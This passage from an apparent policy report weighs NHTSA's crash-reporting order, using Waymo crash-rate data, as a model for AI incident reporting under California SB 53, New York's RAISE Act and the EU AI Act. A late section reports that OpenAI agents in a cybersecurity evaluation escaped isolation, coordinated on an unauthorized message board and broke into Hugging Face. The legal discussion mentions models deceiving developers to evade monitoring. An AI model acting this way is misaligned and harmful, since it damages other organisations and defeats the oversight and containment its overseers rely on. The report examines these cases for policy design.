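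The IIHS team instead read every narrative and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name. If at least two of the three researchers agreed, their answer stood; otherwise all three discussed the case. They first removed incidents that were not on public roads, were not crashes or did not involve the ADS, which left 736. Of these, 159 were at least possibly police-reportable, 64 of them involving driverless Waymo vehicles. The benchmark for human drivers was police-reported crashes in the same urban areas and years, excluding those on freeways, where Waymo did not yet drive without a human.

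| | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% |
| All four | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

The 68% difference does not depend much on the mix of cities. Weighting each city's human rate by Waymo's mileage there gives a difference of 67%. The Austin figure is based on two crashes, so it means little. In San Francisco, the human benchmark covers Oakland and the suburbs as well as the city streets where Waymo drove, which could bias the comparison in either direction.

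The judgment about police reports matters much more. The sample includes 372 driverless Waymo crashes, and the researchers set aside 308 as too minor. If all 372 counted, Waymo's rate would be 7.4 per million miles, well above the human rate. But for Waymo's rate just to match the human rate, the researchers must have wrongly dismissed about 139 of the 308. They probably did not, because only 16% of the crashes they dismissed, across all companies, showed any police involvement in NHTSA's files. If that share applies to Waymo, adding those crashes back would raise its rate to about 2.3 per million miles, still 44% below the human rate.

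Waymo had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile. This figure overstates how much safer its passengers are, because 31 of the 64 vehicles were empty.

IIHS is independent of Waymo, but its study relies on Waymo for the mileage, crash reports and narratives, nearly all of which contained redactions. It also compares Waymo with actual human drivers, including drunk and distracted ones, and a careful, sober driver would be a harder standard. IIHS president David Harkey called the cars safer "on a limited scale" in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). That description is fair, because the evidence that Waymo crashed less often than human drivers on these streets is strong but does not extend to other companies or to places where Waymo has driven little.

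### The apparent fall from 2024 to 2025

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) uses the ADS files as a test case for a general method of tracking harm from AI. The researchers counted 537 incidents in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, and estimated that vehicles drove 57 million miles in the first year and 187 million in the second. The rate fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 incidents per million miles. They estimated a 91% chance that harm per mile was really falling while use grew.

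The method assumes that biases in the data cancel out between years, which works only if crashes are counted the same way each year. In June 2025, NHTSA stopped requiring reports of many minor crashes in which another vehicle hits an ADS vehicle, and the estimate doesn't adjust for this. It allows for an error of about 10% in the counts, but the rule change could have reduced them by far more than that.

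How much more depends on the share of 2025 driving that fell under the new rule and the share of reports that the rule eliminated. Waymo had driven about 50 million driverless miles by the end of 2024, passed 100 million in July 2025 and reached 170.7 million by the end of that year, so roughly two-thirds of its 2025 miles came after June 16. Nobody has measured the share of reports eliminated. The table assumes that two-thirds of all ADS miles came after the change and that the true crash rate was steady during 2025.

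| Share of reports removed by the new rule | 2025 rate if the old rule had stayed | Part of the fall explained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.4 | None |
| 25% | 6.5 | About a quarter |
| 50% | 8.1 | About two-thirds |
| 64% | 9.4 | All |

Even the last row is possible. In 72% of the crashes that Teoh and colleagues studied, the crash was too minor for the police and the ADS vehicle was not the striking vehicle. The rule probably removed a smaller share, because a scrape that damages a sensor can easily cost more than $1,000, and a tow-away still requires a report.

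As a rough check, Waymo's driverless vehicles had 7.4 reported crashes per million miles from 2021 to 2024, and Jang's insurance paper puts the rate under the new rule at 5.6, about a quarter lower. The real fall was probably larger, because Jang's count includes some crashes that the IIHS team would have excluded. But the rule change and better driving would both lower the rate, and the totals don't show how much of the fall came from each.

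The mileage estimates add more doubt. For 2024 the researchers interpolated an industry association's totals. For 2025 they scaled up Waymo's miles, assuming that Waymo did 58.5% of the industry's driving. That figure is the average of Waymo's 49% share of the association's miles and its 68% share of crash reports. Using the share of crash reports as a share of miles assumes that Waymo crashes as often per mile as everyone else. The 2025 rate would be about 4.4 with the 49% share and about 7.5 with the 68% share. The drop from 9.4 to 5.4 is therefore poor evidence that ADS driving became safer in 2025, though it may well have.

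### Which comparisons hold up

Researchers can use the files alone to compare the kinds of crashes that ADS vehicles and human drivers have, if they remove duplicates and don't use tow-aways to measure severity. With Waymo's mileage, they can also compare Waymo with human drivers in the cities where it has driven many miles. To compare a company's crashes before and after the rule changed in June 2025, a researcher should count only crashes that both versions cover, such as those with an airbag deployment or a trip to the hospital, and divide the count by miles driven.

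The published data can't support a ranking of Level 2 systems, because they don't include mileage and carmakers differ too much in how they learn of crashes. Level 2 systems also can't be fairly compared with automated driving systems (ADS), because companies must report minor crashes only for an ADS.

ADS companies' crash reports are hard to compare, even though they look alike. In the IIHS sample, 35% of Cruise's crashes were at least possibly police-reportable, against 18% of Waymo's. Cruise's crashes may have been more severe, or it may have had fewer minor ones. Cruise's driverless crashes were also mostly in San Francisco in 2023, while most of Waymo's were elsewhere and a year later. Mileage broken down by month and place, as IIHS proposes, would let researchers compare the companies' crash rates in the same city and period.

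## Whether the order is a good model for reporting AI incidents

The order is a strong model for how to write and enforce a reporting duty, but a weaker guide to what AI companies should report. It applies only after a physical collision, and many of the AI incidents that worry lawmakers don't involve one.

### What the order gets right

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has used the order most directly as a precedent. Its paper *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) notes that NHTSA investigated 42 crashes that probably involved driver assistance between 2016 and 2021, then recorded 522 crashes involving automation from July 2021 to May 2023. The paper credits the order with part of the increase. The figures are only loosely comparable, because the first counts investigations and the second counts reports, and more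 cars had the technology by 2023. The paper's hospital example is more telling. New York's mandatory system recorded 11,028 adverse events from 1998 to 2003, while a national voluntary system collected 176 from the state over a similar period. The voluntary system accepted only severe events, however, so the true gap is smaller.

NHTSA could issue the order quickly because existing law already gave it the authority. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) argues that other existing regulators may also be able to act on reports of AI harm without new AI-specific powers. This works best where a regulator already covers the product, as NHTSA did with cars, but California and New York had to pass new laws to get reports from developers of general-purpose AI.

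The order's triggers are mostly plain facts, such as an airbag deployment or a trip to the hospital. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, reviewed nine industries and warn that vague thresholds help companies avoid reporting. They give the example of NHTSA's older rules, which were unclear about which defect documents carmakers had to hand over. Carmakers responded by denying that defects existed and giving misleading answers, and one later recalled vehicles for the problem NHTSA had identified. Exemptions also help companies avoid reporting. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, so companies did not report them even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

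Wei and Heim also suggest requiring companies to report severe AI incidents in two stages, as the order already does for crashes, with a quick first report and a fuller one once they have investigated.

The order's record suggests other arguments for it that these researchers do not make. Because NHTSA serves the order on named companies, it is clear who must report. The agency publishes most of each report, so outsiders can find crashes that the press never covered. The order also survived a change of administration, though in reduced form.

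### Mandatory records and press records

Without mandatory reports, researchers depend largely on news stories. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how much information researchers miss this way. In April 2026, they compared self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database, which volunteers and editors compile from press reports, with collision reports that companies testing automated vehicles must send to California within ten days. California's system is separate from NHTSA's order.

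From January 2019 to February 2025, the press database never had more than four incidents in a month, while California's records had up to 22. The correlation between the two monthly counts was only 0.12. The researchers used the same algorithm to look for lasting shifts in the trend of each series. It found five in California's records and three in the press records, and only two matched. The shifts in April 2020, December 2021 and August 2023 appeared only in California's records. The researchers tentatively link them to changes in testing during the pandemic and to Cruise's suspension.

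The result supports mandatory reporting but probably overstates the weakness of the press records. The database includes Tesla crashes and incidents outside California, so the two series do not cover the same events. Some of the shifts in California's data may also reflect how much companies were testing rather than how safely their vehicles drove. The press records were more useful when the researchers read the stories instead of counting them. With some knowledge of the industry, they could see Waymo and Cruise arrive in California and Cruise later leave.

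Mandatory data can also mislead. Lin, Guo and colleagues argued in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (September 2026) that compliance data cannot show which system performs better unless the recorded event fairly measures the ability in question. They said researchers must also know how much people used each system and in what setting, and have a comparison group that suits the claim. A chatbot with ten times as many users will generate more incident reports even if each conversation is equally safe.

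Lin and colleagues advise developers and regulators to decide before deployment what usage data they will need, because companies may not be able to reconstruct it later. Their argument is conceptual, and they have not tested it outside driving, but the order's lack of mileage data shows that the problem is real. An AI reporting system that copied the order's form would not collect the usage data it needed.

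### Harms that do not look like a crash

A crash happens at one place and time, and the people in it usually know about it. Wei and Heim point out that general-purpose AI can also cause psychological manipulation and violations of civil liberties, and that many parties may hold information about an incident. They compare the problem to pesticides, whose harms the US tracks through farm workers, poison control centers, doctors, laboratories and several government agencies. In a European poll they cite, 81% of consumers who had a problem with a product told the retailer or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer, and 10% told a government agency.

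Even counting such harms is difficult. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, ask how to count incidents when one model harms many people. Mengesha and colleagues looked for conversations in which a chatbot had encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, and found two matching entries in the AI Incident Database for 2024 and twelve for 2025. Because a single entry can describe harm to many users, they estimated that the twelve entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harmful conversations.

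An AI developer that runs a model on its own servers can log every exchange, so it is better placed than a carmaker to learn of incidents. Ford, for example, learned of a fatal crash from an online forum. This comparison is an inference, and logs don't show what a user did after closing the chat. Keeping them also raises privacy concerns. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents.

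The order is useful partly because NHTSA can act on what it learns, by demanding more data and ordering recalls. Abraham and colleagues contrast robotaxis with deepfakes, over which no regulator has those powers. After a fatal crash in 2018, Uber immediately suspended its automated driving operations, and regulators knew which company to contact. Deepfake tools had already spread through thousands of copies on the code-sharing site GitHub before anyone tried to govern them.

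This objection is weaker for a model that runs only on its developer's servers, because the developer can change or withdraw it. But a state office that can only receive reports and seek fines has less leverage than NHTSA. *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes going further by involving a government agency in changing a company's safety and security procedures after an incident.

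### The order beside three AI laws

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI. The EU AI Act has separate reporting duties for general-purpose models that pose systemic risk and for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or critical infrastructure.

| | NHTSA's order | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
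|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | In force since January 1, 2026 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | In force for general-purpose models; high-risk rules subject to postponement |
| Who reports | Companies NHTSA has served | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Providers of systemic-risk models; providers and deployers of high-risk systems |
| Trigger | Crash with a listed outcome, system engaged | Critical safety incident | Same definition as California | Serious incident, meaning serious harm to people, property, the environment, infrastructure or fundamental rights |
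| Deadline | 5 days, or the 15th of the next month | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Systemic-risk models: without undue delay. High-risk systems: 2, 10 or 15 days |
| Recipient | NHTSA | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | EU AI Office or national authorities |
| Publication | Monthly, with redactions | Anonymized annual summary from 2027 | Annual report on AI safety risks | None required |
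| Near misses | No | Only some deception by a model | Only some deception by a model | No |
| Maximum penalty | $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million for a related series | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Systemic-risk models: €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. High-risk systems: national rules |

The EU's rules for high-risk AI were due to take effect in August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them. CIO Dive is the source for New York's start date.

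The two state laws share a definition of a critical safety incident, which Sidhu and colleagues set out. It covers four kinds of event:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, or changes or steals them, and this leads to death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
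- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit the behavior.

SB 53 counts a risk as "catastrophic" only if it involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Those thresholds are much higher than the order's airbag-deployment trigger and harder to establish as fact.

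The laws also differ in how sure a company must be before it reports. California requires a report only when an incident has definitely happened, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). Under the New York State Senate's text, New York's 72-hour deadline also starts once a developer has enough facts to reasonably believe an incident has happened. Under NHTSA's order, even an unverified allegation starts the deadline. This would suit AI incidents whose cause is disputed, but it would also produce more false alarms.

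The maximum fines that Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) reported for New York are higher than California's. But NHTSA's maximum increases with each day a report is late, so a carmaker that files a single report 36 days late could owe more than $1 million, California's limit for one violation.

None of the three AI laws requires authorities to publish individual reports. New York's office will issue annual reports on AI safety risks, according to *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*, by the law firm Fisher Phillips. Annual summaries will not let outsiders check a company's account of an incident or reanalyze the data, as researchers have done with the order's files. Details of a security flaw can help attackers, which is a reason for some secrecy but not for withholding every report.

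### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unauthorized message board, and about 700 had joined the attack.

A regulator writing a similar rule for AI would almost certainly have named OpenAI among the companies required to report. The order's definition of notice would also have worked well, since even an unverified complaint from Hugging Face or alert from OpenAI's own systems would have started the reporting period.

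The requirement for a physical impact would have excluded the break-in. An AI rule would need a digital equivalent, such as unauthorized access to another organization's computers. In most cases, a company could confirm such access about as objectively as a carmaker can confirm that an airbag deployed.

It is less obvious how a crash-style rule would treat a test. The order covers prototypes as well as cars on sale, if the crash happens on a public road. If a test car broke through the fence of a private track and hit someone in the street, its maker would have to report the crash. By the same logic, OpenAI's duty to report would depend on whether the agents had reached someone else's systems, not on whether the company had released the model.

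It is less certain whether the three AI laws would have required a report. SB 53 was in force, but the break-in does not appear to have killed or injured anyone or caused close to $1 billion in damage, which leaves the clause on deception. OpenAI would have had to report within 15 days if the agents had deceived it to get around its controls and had shown a materially higher catastrophic risk. It could argue that the evaluation was designed to elicit such behavior, but a test of hacking skill does not necessarily test whether agents will deceive the company running it. OpenAI would have been the first to judge these questions.

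The RAISE Act was not yet in force. The same questions would have come up under it, but OpenAI would have had only 72 hours to report once it reasonably believed that a critical safety incident had occurred.

The EU AI Act's reporting duty for systemic-risk models would apply if the break-in had caused serious harm to property or breached laws that protect fundamental rights, which could include data protection laws. OpenAI would then have had to report it without undue delay. However, the act exempts testing before a model goes on the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions, and it is arguable whether a test that escapes into the real world counts. The reporting duty for high-risk systems probably would not apply, since a hacking evaluation is not one of the act's high-risk uses.

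So a large AI developer's agents could break into another company's systems without any of these laws clearly requiring a report. A short factual trigger would have settled whether one was required.

### Near misses

In May 2026 NHTSA refused to extend the order to near misses or successful interventions by automation, partly because of the burden on companies. It had also just narrowed the order to the kinds of crashes that had been most useful in its investigations, and did not want to add new kinds of report.

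Reporting near misses could be an enormous burden. Wei and Heim cite a healthcare estimate that near misses may be up to 300 times as common as harmful events. NHTSA expects about 9,100 initial crash reports a year. If companies also reported 300 near misses for each of these, they would file another 2.7 million reports a year. At NHTSA's own figures for time and wages, that would cost about $690 million a year, compared with $2.4 million now. This is a worst case based on healthcare, and a sensible rule would cover only some near misses, but it makes NHTSA's reluctance easier to understand.

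NHTSA can also learn a lot without them. Cars crash often enough to reveal patterns, as they did in the Tesla visibility case.

A reporting system meant to prevent AI catastrophes can't depend on several of them happening before a pattern emerges. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents harmed nobody, and fewer than 1% caused major harm. If AI incidents are at all similar, a rule limited to actual harm would miss most of the useful evidence, including nearly all the warnings that precede a disaster. Sidhu and colleagues note that other high-risk industries routinely monitor near misses, but AI has no widely adopted system for doing so.

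Companies may be reluctant to report near misses to an agency that can punish them. Wei and Heim find that reporting systems rarely both encourage learning and hold companies accountable, and that near-miss reporting is usually voluntary. Their leading example is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs because NASA does not regulate airlines. NASA removes identifying details from the reports, and the aviation regulator generally can't use them for enforcement. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, proposes a confidential federal hub for AI incidents that would borrow from aviation, medicine and cybersecurity.

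That success may not carry over to AI. When the railroad regulator set up a similar program, only 23 of 800 companies took part. Wei and Heim expect AI developers to be hard to recruit too, because they compete intensely and have been reluctant to share technical information.

The railroad experience is a reason to make some near-miss reports mandatory. The requirement could cover a short list of events that a company can recognize without judging a model's intentions, such as an agent leaving its test environment or using credentials that nobody gave it. This list combines these researchers' case for near-miss reporting with the order's factual triggers, but none of them proposes it in this form. It would have covered the Hugging Face break-in, though it would miss slower harms such as manipulation. Nobody knows how many reports it would produce, so a regulator would need to start with a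 narrow list and adjust it, as NHTSA has done with crashes.
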